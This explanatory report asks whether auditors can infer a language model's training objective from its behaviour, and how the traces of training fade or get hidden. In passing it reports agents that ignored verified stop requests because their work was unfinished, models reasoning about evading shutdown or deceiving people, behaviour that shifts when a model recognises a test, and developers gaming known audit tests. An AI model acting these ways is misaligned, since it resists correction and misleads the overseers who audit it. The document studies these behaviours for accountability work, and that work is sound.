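# Hiding the traces of training in a language model's behaviour

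## What is a training signature, and what does it mean to hide one?

Companies build large language models in two stages. First, the model learns to predict text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time from an enormous collection of documents. The second stage, post-training, is all the further training that turns this text predictor into something that answers questions, refuses some requests or works through a programming job on its own. Developers often publish little about post-training, so outsiders who want to know what a developer trained a model to do have to rely on behavioural inference, which means reasoning backwards from the model's behaviour to its training. This works only if training leaves traces in the behaviour, and those traces can disappear by design or by accident.

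Post-training is a loose label. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) lists 48 techniques for changing an existing model, some of which involve no training. Three matter most here. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies example answers and trains the model to reproduce them. In preference optimisation, people or another model pick the better of two answers, and training shifts the model towards the preferred answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a separate process scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. When the scoring is done by an automatic check, such as a unit test for code or a comparison with the known answer to a maths problem, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

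Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, write the goal of reinforcement learning as maximising the average of

r(x, y)/c − D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the score for answer y to prompt x, c is a constant, and the D_KL term measures how far the model π has drifted from the model it started as, π_ref. The penalty for drifting keeps the model near its starting point, and a model can only earn reward for things it happens to try. In one of their experiments with an all-or-nothing reward, a model that began by producing a target film quotation about 3.5% of the time eventually learned to produce it. A smaller model that began at about 0.5% never did. So the same reward can leave a strong mark on one model and none on another, which is awkward for anyone trying to read the marks.

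A model's training objective is what the process rewarded or trained the model to imitate, which may differ from what the developer intended. The model's behaviour is at best evidence about the training objective.

### Why an outsider might care about the objective

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property behind a commercial AI product, and companies guard it accordingly. They also describe a case where an unexamined objective did harm. Around 2017, one objective in Facebook's news feed ranking weighted emoji reactions five times as heavily as likes. The company's own data scientists found that posts which drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and a whistleblower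 made it public in 2021.

Suppose a developer trains a language model as an agent, which works through a task in many steps with tools such as a command line, and rewards it only for finishing tasks. The agent earns nothing if it stops halfway because somebody told it to, so the training might make it less willing to accept correction. This worry has some theoretical support. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no agent which simply maximises a single stream of reward can meet all five standard criteria for accepting correction, across a class of environments that includes an off switch and a way to tamper with the reward. A related argument by Krakovna and Kramar relies on a strong assumption about real training. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the argument requires that an agent be equally likely to learn any of the reward functions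 that would have performed optimally in training.

Current models are sometimes unwilling to stop. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recorded work sessions and gave seven models a tool for checking that the request came from the authorised operator. Non-compliance was rare overall, at 0.8% to 3.6% of responses depending on the set of tasks, but Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7% on one set of command-line tasks. Some agents confirmed that the request was genuine and carried on anyway, saying that the work was unfinished. The experiment compared finished models and did not vary their training, so it gives a reason to care about the objective but does not show its effect.

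*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tracked a feared behaviour through training. It put the same 76 scenarios to 16 saved copies of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developer released copies from successive stages of post-training. Another model judged whether each answer contained reasoning about evading shutdown, deceiving people or similar behaviour. The rate was 25.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 38.2% after preference optimisation, 46.1% around step 200 of RLVR and 11.8% at the end. Because the final rate was lower than the rate before RLVR, anyone who treated such reasoning as a sign of RLVR would have misread the finished model. The two judge models agreed on only 69% of verdicts on average, and the study covers one model family answering written scenarios, so the rise and fall is more reliable than the individual percentages.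 Researchers need experiments to show that a feared behaviour is a signature of the training objective people fear.

### Signatures as likelihood ratios

Evidence about some other hidden fact is easy to mistake for evidence about the objective. Finlayson's university lecture *Accountability and Forensics in the Era of Closed Language Models* (2026) surveys several such facts.

One question is which model sits behind an interface. In September 2024 a developer announced Reflection 70B as the world's top open model, and three days later a user alleged that its public interface was really Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an added prompt and a filter that deleted the word "Claude". Another question is whether a model was trained on a particular document. That is hard to settle because a good model predicts all likely text well, including text it wasn't trained on. A third is whether a developer trained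 the model on the outputs of another model, its teacher (distillation). Finlayson warns that models with similar data and architectures can look identical in behaviour without any copying.

This report is concerned with the training objective, and success at identifying a model, its training data or its teacher does not transfer to inferring that objective. Finlayson lists how a developer trained a model as an open question, even when the weights are public. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) describes a way to infer objectives from how answers change across successive training checkpoints, but outsiders usually lack those checkpoints.

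A training signature is a measurable feature S of a model's behaviour that is more likely under one kind of training than under another. For two candidate objectives, A and B, its strength is the likelihood ratio

P(S | A) / P(S | B)

or how many times more often the feature appears in models with objective A than in models with objective B. Multiply the odds on A before the test by this ratio, and the product is the odds after finding the feature. In the language of hypothesis testing, which Cen and Alur recommend for audits, the ratio is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. A ratio of 1 means that the finding carries no information. To hide a signature is to push the ratio towards 1, either by making the feature rarer in A models or by making it commoner in B models.

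The description of a feature has to include the test conditions. When Biyani and colleagues removed the tool for verifying stop requests, Claude Fable 5's non-compliance on the command-line tasks rose from 0.0% to 23.0%. Ignoring stop requests with the tool and ignoring them without it are therefore separate features, each with its own ratio.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a more trivial signature. ChatGPT had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. Replies in an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per reply as elsewhere. That figure only resembles the ratio above, because it compares replies under different instructions, not models with different objectives. An outsider could have guessed at the reward from these replies, but checking the guess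 required OpenAI's internal evidence. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style had scored answers with creature words above answers without them in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. The company had neither intended this nor known about it.

### What the auditor can see

How well someone can measure a signature depends on their access to the model. The table lists kinds of access roughly from least to most, though a company can grant access to reasoning traces without log-probabilities, or the reverse.

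| Access | What the auditor gets | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Final text | Answers to prompts of the auditor's choice | The behaviour of the product as users meet it, filters and hidden instructions included |
| Reasoning traces | The text the model writes while working towards an answer | Help in telling a refusal from an inability, and stated reasons for a choice |
| Log-probabilities | The logarithm of the probability the model gives to a token | Small leanings that a handful of sampled answers would miss |
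| Fine-tuning | Permission to train the model further | A search for dormant abilities and habits |
| Weights | The model's parameters, and with them its internal activations | Study of the mechanism, and everything that log-probabilities offer |

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, use "black-box" for access to inputs and outputs alone, "grey-box" for a partial view of the internals, such as probabilities, and "white-box" for full access. They add "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to documents, code and data from development. An auditor with complete and truthful training records would have little need to use a model's behaviour to infer how it was trained.

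Even evaluators whom companies invite to test a model before its release often have only black-box access, sometimes with reasoning traces, and days rather than weeks to work, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Two outside bodies had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. People who test the commercial product also face its guardrails and query limits, and the query limits can leave them with too few samples for a firm result.

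### Who or what does the hiding

A developer may deliberately hide the objective. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the black-box tests can change what a model does on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. The Reflection 70B affair, if the allegation was right, was also a deliberate disguise, but of a model's identity rather than its objective.

Ordinary product work can remove the same evidence, even when no one has auditors in mind. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. It also removed the reward behind the habit and filtered creature words from the training data. It made these changes because the goblins annoyed people. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the company added an instruction to its coding product, Codex, to suppress the habit. Such an instruction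 hides the habit without changing the model's weights, so an auditor who can run the model without the instruction can still find it. Filtering the data before training leaves much less to find.

A model may also answer differently in a test if it can tell the test from ordinary use (evaluation awareness). In the example of the agent that earned reward only for finishing tasks, this is the most worrying case. Training away the agent's refusal to stop may also fix the underlying problem, but an agent that stops during tests and keeps going in ordinary use still has the problem, and the tests don't reveal it.

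### A worked example of removal

In an invented example, 100 of 200 models have objective A. The signature appears in 90 of those and in 10 of the other 100. If an auditor finds the signature in one of the 200 models, the probability that the model has objective A is 90%, because 90 of the 100 models with the signature have that objective. If the auditor does not find it, the probability is 10%, because 10 of the 100 models without the signature have objective A.

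Now suppose half of the developers with objective A remove the signature, and removal always works. Only 45 of the A models still show it, along with the same 10 others, so about 82% of the models with the signature (45 of 55) have objective A. But 55 A models now lack it, along with 90 others, so about 38% of the models without the signature (55 of 145) also have objective A. The last row of the table instead assumes that product work removes the signature from half of all models, whatever their objective.

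| Invented case | Probability of A if the signature is found | Probability of A if it is not found |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody removes it | 90% | 10% |
| Half of the A developers remove it | 82% | 38% |
| Half of all models lose it through product work | 90% | 37% |

Removal mainly weakens clean verdicts. The absence of the signature was good evidence of innocence, but either kind of removal makes it weak evidence. A positive finding remains surprisingly strong evidence. In this example, eight in nine of the A developers would have to remove the signature before finding it stopped being informative. Product work removes the signature at the same rate among A developers and the others, so it doesn't weaken a positive finding.

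How much this matters depends on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur distinguish audits that presume compliance, where the auditor must find evidence of a breach, from audits that presume a breach, where the developer must produce evidence against it. Under a presumption of compliance, removal lets more A models through (the test now catches 45 in 100 instead of 90), but most of the models it flags still have objective A. Under a presumption of breach, the developer would offer a clean test in its defence, but this is weak evidence if a model that passes still has a 38% chance of having objective A.

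### Signatures without the objective

Positive findings become less reliable when models without objective A start to show the signature. More of the models that test positive will then never have had the objective, and the auditor will start to accuse the wrong developers. This can happen even if nobody is hiding anything.

The goblin case shows how a trained habit can spread beyond the conditions in which it was rewarded. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy instructions, yet during training the creature words rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. Developers also reuse a model's outputs as examples in later training, which passes the habit on. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, and a search of its fine-tuning data found many examples containing the words. An outsider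 who inferred from the goblins that the product had a Nerdy personality would have been wrong. The case is not a pure false positive, however, because GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI found the faulty reward and may have included it.

A model can also pick up traits by training on another model's output, even when the copied text looks unrelated to those traits. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*, trained a student model on a single word from a teacher per prompt. They chose prompts on which the common ancestor of both models was almost indifferent between two ordinary words, so that the teacher's choice reflected its later training. The student improved at scientific knowledge, commonsense reasoning and reading comprehension, although the words were unrelated to these skills. The method transferred ability, and it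 depended on teacher and student sharing an ancestor. It is an open question whether an unwillingness to stop would spread in the same way, but if it did, a student could show the signature of a task-only reward that its own developer never used.

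## Which traces of training can be read from a released model?

When a developer isn't trying to hide the traces of training, how well outsiders can read them depends on what they want to know. They can tell from text alone which of several known models wrote an answer, and often which model's outputs a developer used to train a new one. Text is much less useful for finding out whether a particular problem was in the training data. Evidence about the training objective is the weakest, and two methods designed to recover the objective both need an earlier copy of the model, which outsiders seldom have.

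### Which model wrote the answer

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 answers from each of five assistants (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3), using the same set of prompts. They fine-tuned a text classifier on 10,000 answers per assistant and tested it on the rest. It identified the right assistant 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. An auditor needs access only to the final text for this method, but needs plenty of it from every candidate. The classifier can only choose among the five assistants, so it would attribute an answer from a sixth model to one of them.

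Much of the trace is in word choice, since shuffling the words of every answer barely lowered the accuracy. Some of it must lie elsewhere, because accuracy stayed above 90% when another model rephrased or translated the answers, and well above chance even for summaries. In a parallel test on four open models, accuracy was 96.3% on ordinary answers and 91.4% when the prompt asked for plain text without lists or bold type. For the chat assistants, the first token of an answer was enough to get about half of the cases right.

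Models from the same family are harder to tell apart. The classifier reached 59.8% accuracy on four sizes of Qwen2.5, where guessing would give 25%. A change in sampling method is barely detectable. When Sun and colleagues tried to tell two methods apart on a single model, their best accuracy was 59.6%, where guessing would give 50%.

In one experiment, a classifier could distinguish Qwen2.5-7B's answers before post-training from its answers afterwards with 96.8% accuracy, so post-training leaves a detectable trace. The experiment doesn't show whether that trace reveals the training objective, because it included only one post-trained version. A model trained to be polite and a model trained to finish tasks might both be easy to distinguish from the original model, even if they were hard to distinguish from each other.

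### Why likelihood tests fail after reinforcement learning

Researchers who ask whether a developer trained a model on a particular example usually suspect that benchmark problems leaked into the training data. They score a detector by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random training example above a random example the developer did not use. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

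Most detectors rely on log-probabilities, and supervised fine-tuning gives them something to work with. It lowers the loss

− Σ log p(r_t | q, r_<t)

where q is the question, r_t is token number t of the example answer and r_<t is everything before that token. Lowering the loss means raising the probability of exactly those tokens. An auditor who holds the same example can check whether the model gives the answer a suspiciously high probability.

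Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, explain why this check stops working after reinforcement learning. The training set now contains questions but no example solutions to imitate. If o is the model's own attempt at question q and r(o) is its score, the update follows the average of

r(o) ∇ log π(o | q)

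where ∇ log π(o | q) is the change to the weights that would make attempt o more likely.

The auditor has the question but not the attempts that training made more likely. Training did not optimise the probability of the question's wording. There may also be a published solution, but the model could have reached the right result by another route and never written anything like it. The probability of either text is therefore weak evidence of whether the question was in the training set.

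### Detecting problems from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes a model's answers to a training problem more similar to each other. In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with two methods of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for 200 steps, or about six passes through the data. At intervals during training, they sampled 32 answers to each of 300 training problems. The answers grew more alike in wording, logic and meaning, and the algebra in them converged fastest. Between steps 50 and 200, the number of symbolic fragments that recurred in at least half of the answers to a problem rose from 856 to 4,673.

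Repetition also increased on problems outside the training set, where the figure rose from 840 to 3,476. It is therefore partly a general effect of the training (diversity collapse), so any detector has to distinguish training problems from others by the degree of repetition.

Zhang, Yue and colleagues built Min-kNN Distance, a detector that needs only the text a model produces. The auditor samples 32 answers to a problem. For each pair of answers, the auditor counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, then divides by the length of the longer answer to get a distance. The score is the average of the ten smallest distances between an answer and its nearest neighbour, and a low score suggests that the problem was in the training set. Across eight models, the AUC averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.57 to 0.80. On one model, rewording the problems lowered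 the AUC only slightly, from 0.72 to 0.71.

Self-Critique, the detector that Tao and colleagues proposed, looks for stubbornness instead. The auditor gets the model's most confident answer to a problem, shows the answer back to the model and asks for a different solution. For each token of both answers, the auditor then computes the entropy

H_t = − Σ p(v) log p(v)

where the sum runs over every token v that could have come next. Entropy is near zero where the model had only one plausible continuation and higher where several were open. If the two answers have similar entropy from start to finish, the model has probably stayed on the same path despite the request, which suggests training on that problem. The average AUC over four sets of problems was 0.70 for one 7-billion-parameter model and 0.64 for another, while three standard likelihood tests scored between 0.42 and 0.53.

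Tao and colleagues call their method black-box, but it needs token probabilities, so it requires more than text-only access. On one set of competition problems, using only the three most likely tokens at each position instead of fifty lowered the AUC only slightly, from 0.72 to 0.70.

Both detectors failed a more realistic test. In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) post-trained the open 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3 on 2.15 million supervised fine-tuning examples, 260,000 preference pairs and 170,000 reinforcement learning prompts. Before each stage, they set aside 250 examples in each of four areas (maths, coding, following instructions and general questions). They then tested whether twelve detectors could tell these from 250 examples that the model did train on. Both groups came from the same datasets, and classifiers given the examples but not the model could barely separate them,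 with average AUCs of 0.52 to 0.53.

The table compares average AUCs for three detectors on models that had gone through reinforcement learning.

| Detector | Self-Critique experiments (two models) | Min-kNN experiments (eight models) | WildTrace benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (a standard likelihood test) | 0.51 and 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Self-Critique | 0.70 and 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Min-kNN Distance | Not tested | 0.70 | 0.51 |

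Self-Critique had already dropped to chance when Zhang, Yue and colleagues tested it, even though four of their eight models were trained with the recipe from the original experiments. Two of the four problem sets in those experiments were editions of a 30-problem maths competition, so some of the original figures come from comparisons with only about 15 problems on each side.

The choice of unused problems may have inflated Min-kNN's scores. For four of its eight models, the training problems came from the model's own training set and the unused ones from five other collections, mostly of competition maths. A detector can score well on such a comparison by picking up differences between the collections. This effect can be large. Zhang, Liu and Wei found that a perplexity test separated coding problems from general questions with an AUC of 0.908 when the model had trained on neither. Two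 collections of maths problems differ less than coding problems and general questions do. Min-kNN also averaged 0.68 on the other four models, where the comparison was better controlled, so mismatched collections can't fully explain its scores.

Repetition in training may explain the rest. In the controlled Min-kNN experiments, the training data included each test problem three times, in a set of 500 or 1,000. The reinforcement learning for WildTrace ran for 450 steps with batches of 64, and if each batch held 64 prompts, a typical prompt came up once at most. A related experiment on supervised fine-tuning is consistent with this. A likelihood detector averaged 0.80 when the model was trained on 10,000 examples and 0.50 when it was trained on 100,000. Comparing the model's scores with those of a base model raised the second figure to 0.73, but at full scale the comparison added no more than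 0.02.

Zhang, Liu and Wei drew their reinforcement-learning examples only from prompts on which some attempts had scored better than others. Every prompt therefore gave the model something to learn from, so a failure to learn doesn't explain the detectors' poor results. Current methods are close to useless for ordinary large-scale training, though a detector might do better on a model trained many times on a small set of problems. WildTrace covers one model family at one size.

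Min-kNN is also not specific to reinforcement learning, because it can also detect distillation. On a model that its developer had distilled from a reasoning model, it identified the distillation prompts with an AUC of 0.76. Imitating the teacher's answers was enough to produce the signature in the student.

Even with a perfect detector, an auditor would learn only which problems the developer used, not what the developer rewarded. For the same coding problem, the developer could reward code that passes the tests, code that is short, or an explanation that another model rates highly.

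### Which teacher a student learned from

A teacher model leaves a much more robust trace in its student. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents SCOUT, a method for identifying the teacher that needs only current text from the suspected student and from each candidate teacher. It doesn't need log-probabilities or an older copy of the student.

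SCOUT replaces every word with its part of speech and counts runs of three to five tags, which keeps the grammar and drops most of the content. Models differ recognisably in these patterns. On maths problems, Llama 3.3 70B often uses headings such as "Step 1", Qwen3-8B repeatedly writes "let me", and GPT-OSS-120B leaves out articles and subjects. SCOUT averages the counts for each candidate into a profile and discards the 15% of patterns that vary least between candidates. It then measures how far the student's answers are from each profile.

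The raw distance can mislead, because some candidates write in a generic style that is close to everybody's. SCOUT corrects for this with the score

Z(S, T) = average over prompts of [δ_i(S, T) − μ_i(T)] / σ(T)

where δ_i(S, T) is the distance between student S's answer to prompt i and the profile of candidate T. The term μ_i(T) is the average distance of the other candidates' answers from that same profile, and σ(T) is the spread of those distances. A low score means that the student is closer to T than one would expect of an unrelated model. The candidate with the lowest score wins, unless the runner-up is so close that SCOUT should give no verdict.

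Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on twelve public models descended from two that DeepSeek had distilled from its reasoning model R1. Other groups had made the twelve by training those two further. Ten had gone through reward-based training or self-play with no new text from R1, and the other two had been trained on more R1 text. SCOUT had ten candidate teachers to choose from, and it picked R1 for all twelve models on each of four sets of prompts, two of maths and two of general conversation. It also picked R1 for the two distilled parents and, correctly, a candidate other than R1 for each of the two models as they were before distillation.

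Competing methods performed poorly on conversation. An older text-only classifier detected R1 in 9 of the 12 descendants on maths prompts but in only 1 of 12 on conversation. A method that compares log-probabilities with those of an earlier copy of the student got all 12 right on maths when that copy came from before the distillation, but only 3 of 12 when it came from just after. An outsider may have no way of knowing whether a copy predates the distillation.

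All twelve descendants came from R1, so this test provides little evidence about false accusations. To test for false accusations, Jang and colleagues trained two groups of 19 small students on text from known teachers, then removed the true teacher from the list of candidates. SCOUT made no accusations in either group. With the true teacher on the list, it correctly identified the teacher for 18 of 19 students on maths and 15 of 19 on conversation. The cut-off for giving a verdict was less reliable in new cases. When a teacher was not used to set the cut-off, the number of correct decisions on maths (whether to accept a candidate or abstain) fell from 74 to 58 out of 76.

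A verdict depends on the list of candidates the auditor supplies, and the auditor is much less likely to name the exact teacher when many of the candidates are closely related. Some evidence may also be missing, because some of R1's most characteristic patterns ("Alright, so I have") come from its reasoning, which a provider may choose not to show.

### What later training preserves and what it overwrites

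The descendants also show which traces survive ordinary later training. Jang and colleagues followed thirteen public series of checkpoints, with five different teachers, from before distillation to the end of post-training. The teacher's signature appeared during supervised fine-tuning and remained at every later checkpoint, through preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. Later training could weaken the signature, although none of the 12 R1 descendants lost it. On one set of maths prompts, only 3 of the 12 had a stronger signature than their parent.

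A likely reason is that reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts. If those attempts already contain "let me" in every other sentence, a reward for correct answers doesn't specifically discourage the phrase. Supervised fine-tuning on someone else's text discourages it by training the model to reproduce that text word for word.

Experiments on a change of teacher fit this explanation. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned students of one teacher again on text from another, in 36 combinations. A quarter of the way through this second round, SCOUT identified the second teacher in all 36. In a further 18 runs, they removed the second teacher from the list of candidates to test whether SCOUT could still detect the first. It could early in the second round, but by the end it identified the first teacher in only 6 of 18 runs, the rate expected from guessing. A developer with nothing to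 hide could easily cause this by switching suppliers of training text, so failing to detect a teacher is weak evidence that the developer never used it.

Jang and colleagues also prove a limit that holds for any method based on outputs. Suppose a model has one of two possible training histories, equally likely beforehand. Then an auditor who sees only outputs can be right with probability at most

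(1 + TV) / 2

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two histories give to any set of outputs. If TV is 0.2, no analysis of those outputs can be right more than 60% of the time. If the two histories lead to identical outputs, the best possible auditor is guessing. More prompts can raise TV, but only if the histories lead to different behaviour somewhere.

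The limit applies to objectives as well as teachers. Suppose one agent earns reward for finishing tasks, and another earns the same reward but is penalised for ignoring a request to stop. If nobody ever asks either agent to stop during training, the penalty never applies, so the two training runs are the same and produce the same model. Nobody could tell from testing the models which reward the developer had written down, but this wouldn't matter because both would carry the same risk.

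SCOUT's success does not help distinguish objectives. It gave the same result for all twelve descendants, even though different groups had trained them further using different methods. A test for teachers should do this, but it means the result has a likelihood ratio of 1 as evidence about what those groups rewarded.

### Recovering the objective

The most direct attempt to recover an objective uses inverse reinforcement learning, a method borrowed from robotics that infers from an agent's actions what reward it seems to pursue. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) applied it to two small language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They first trained a reward model, R*, that scores text by how free it is of toxic language. They then trained the language models with reinforcement learning using R*, and tried to reconstruct R* from what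 the trained models wrote. Because they already had R*, they could check the reconstruction against it.

The reconstruction has the form

R̂(o) = w · h(o) + b

where h(o) is the internal representation of text o in the model from before reinforcement learning, and w and b are numbers to fit. For each prompt, the method takes a non-toxic output from the trained model and a toxic output from the earlier one. It adjusts w and b until the first scores higher than the second, and the penalty for getting a pair the wrong way round is twice as steep. The finished R̂ classified text as toxic or non-toxic with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger. Joselowitz and colleagues also used R̂ to train new models, which did about as well on toxicity benchmarks as models trained with the original reward, or better.

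These figures are weaker evidence of recovery than they look. The researchers knew that the objective concerned toxicity and sorted the outputs into toxic and non-toxic text. A classifier could learn to recognise toxic language from that sorting alone, whatever the reinforcement learning had rewarded. An auditor who didn't know what the developer had rewarded wouldn't know how to sort the outputs.

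Accuracy on toxicity labels is also a poor measure of whether R̂ matches R*. The reconstructed function agreed with the labels slightly more often than R* did, so the two functions must disagree about some texts. Joselowitz and colleagues acknowledge that many different rewards are consistent with the same behaviour, a problem known as non-identifiability. For example, a reward for being civil and a reward for avoiding a list of rude words might produce much the same answers to everyday prompts but very different answers to a prompt that invites a politely worded insult.

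The method also requires extensive access. It needs text from the model before and after reinforcement learning, and the weights of the earlier model to compute h(o). The checkpoint method in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* has the same problem. Both methods are feasible for an open model such as OLMo 3, but developers of such models tend to publish the training data and recipe as well.

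The methods that identify a model or its teacher can use labelled examples, because anyone can collect text from GPT-4o, Claude or R1 and know which model wrote it. There is no comparable set of models that differ only in what their developers rewarded. Commercial models differ in their starting point, data, teachers and objectives all at once, so an auditor who finds a difference between two of them can't tell which of these caused it. The SCOUT experiments show that the teacher's style alone can persist through all later training.

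Researchers could build a stock of models trained for known objectives. The groups of 19 student models that Jang and colleagues trained are a good template, since they cover several base models, each trained on text from different known teachers. To do the same for objectives, researchers would start from the same few base models and reward some copies for finishing tasks, some for finishing tasks while obeying requests to stop, and some for pleasing a judge. Auditors who had only the models' text would then try to sort them by objective, and the set would include some models whose objectives were not on the auditors' list. The results would give the true and false positive rates needed to calculate a likelihood ratio. The toxicity experiment tested only one known objective, so it could not show how often the method would find that objective in a model trained for something else.

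## Does restoring the variety of outputs remove the evidence?

A post-trained model often gives much the same answer when asked the same question sixteen times. Outsiders can measure this narrowing (diversity collapse) by repeating prompts, so it is an obvious place to look for traces of training. Developers have good reasons to undo it, since users want stories that differ and researchers who simulate survey respondents want a spread of opinions. Narrow output mostly does not point to a particular training objective, so restoring variety mostly would not hide one.

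### What counts as variety

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured diversity in four ways, because answers can differ in wording, in meaning or in what they claim.

Lexical diversity concerns wording. It counts the different words and short word sequences in a set of answers and divides by the number one would expect from random draws, so that long answers don't look varied merely because they are long. Semantic diversity concerns meaning. A separate model converts each answer i into a list of numbers e_i, called an embedding, which places texts with similar meanings close together. The score is

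1 − average of cos(e_i, e_j)

over all pairs of answers. It is 0 if all the answers have the same embedding and close to 1 if they have little in common.

Logical diversity concerns claims. For each pair, a classifier estimates the probability that one answer implies the other and the probability that it contradicts it. The score is

1 − average of [P(implies) − P(contradicts)]

so 0 means that the answers all imply each other, 1 means that they are unrelated, and anything above 1 means that contradictions outweigh agreement. The fourth measure, the Vendi score, turns the embeddings into an effective number of different answers, from 1 for sixteen copies to 16 for sixteen unrelated texts. It uses the same embeddings as semantic diversity, so agreement between those two is not independent confirmation.

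For example, "take the job" and "I would accept the offer" use different words but mean nearly the same thing. "Take the job" and "don't take the job" share a topic and most of their words but contradict each other.

Whether post-training appears to increase or reduce variety can depend on the measure. When Karouzos and colleagues prompted an open model for short stories before and after post-training, lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Sixteen stories from the base model (the model before post-training) counted as 6.9 different ones, and sixteen from the post-trained model as about 2.6. An auditor who measured only lexical diversity would have concluded that post-training made the model more varied. A judge model rated the post-trained model's stories as better in more than 97% of comparisons.

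### Where one family of models lost its variety

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, including the open model, on 15 tasks. The tasks covered summaries, code, maths, instructions, stories and questions on which people's values differ. Each checkpoint gave 16 answers per prompt with the same sampling settings, and the comparison excluded any reasoning before the final answer.

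The checkpoints belong to three lines that start from the same base model. The developer fine-tuned the Think line on about 2.3 million reasoning examples from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line continues from that Think checkpoint, with 2.2 million further examples that come from a wider range of sources and have no reasoning traces. Both lines then went through preference optimisation and RLVR. The third line, a group of six models, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives the change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

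| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | No such stage | No such stage | −7 | 93% |

In the Think line, the loss of variety came almost entirely from distillation, in which the model imitated two teachers. The model kept 38% of its variety after supervised fine-tuning and 38% at the end, so an auditor could not have used this measure to tell whether any reinforcement learning took place in between. The two finished lines are also hard to tell apart, at 38% and 34%, even though their training data differed a great deal.

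The six models trained by reinforcement learning alone may have kept their variety because training barely changed them, so the 93% does not prove that reinforcement learning is harmless to variety. Training barely improved their accuracy. On a benchmark of school maths problems, they were right on the first attempt between 50% and 61% of the time, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. In the Instruct line, where the model had more variety left to lose, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's diversity on the same problems.

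One result links diversity to what a model was rewarded for. Among the models trained by reinforcement learning alone, the one rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, and the one rewarded for working code kept 88%. Models rewarded for maths fell in between. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that more specific rewards reduce a model's diversity more. The pattern is too unstable for an auditor to rely on. On a set of everyday instructions, the coding model scored 0.178 for semantic diversity, against 0.319 for the base model, but a second coding model that trained for longer scored 0.314. The two coding models differed more on this task than models with different rewards did on average.

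Some of the lost variety also consisted of wrong answers. Wrong answers tend to differ from each other and from the right one, so a model that stops making mistakes becomes less varied even if it can produce as many correct solutions as before. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, more than 80% of the narrowing remained on instructions with checkable constraints and around 60% on maths, but less than 10% on one coding benchmark. A comparison of two models' diversity is therefore hard to interpret unless the models are about equally accurate.

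### How reinforcement learning narrows correct answers

A benchmark called ModeBench avoids the problem of errors. It consists of tasks with several correct solutions, such as colouring a graph so that no two neighbouring points match, and a program checks both whether an answer is right and which solution it uses. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, calculate

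1 − Σ q_c²

where q_c is the share of correct answers that use solution c. This is the probability that two correct answers use different solutions. They trained the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B with three versions of RLVR on each of five kinds of task, and the score fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. On Python problems, the model began by solving 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way, and one version of the training cut that to as few as 22.

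So RLVR can cause narrow output. The reason has little to do with what the developer wanted, as Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) show in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. In a simplified model of training, let p_i be the probability of outcome i and a_i its advantage, meaning its reward minus the average reward. The ratio between two outcomes then changes at the rate

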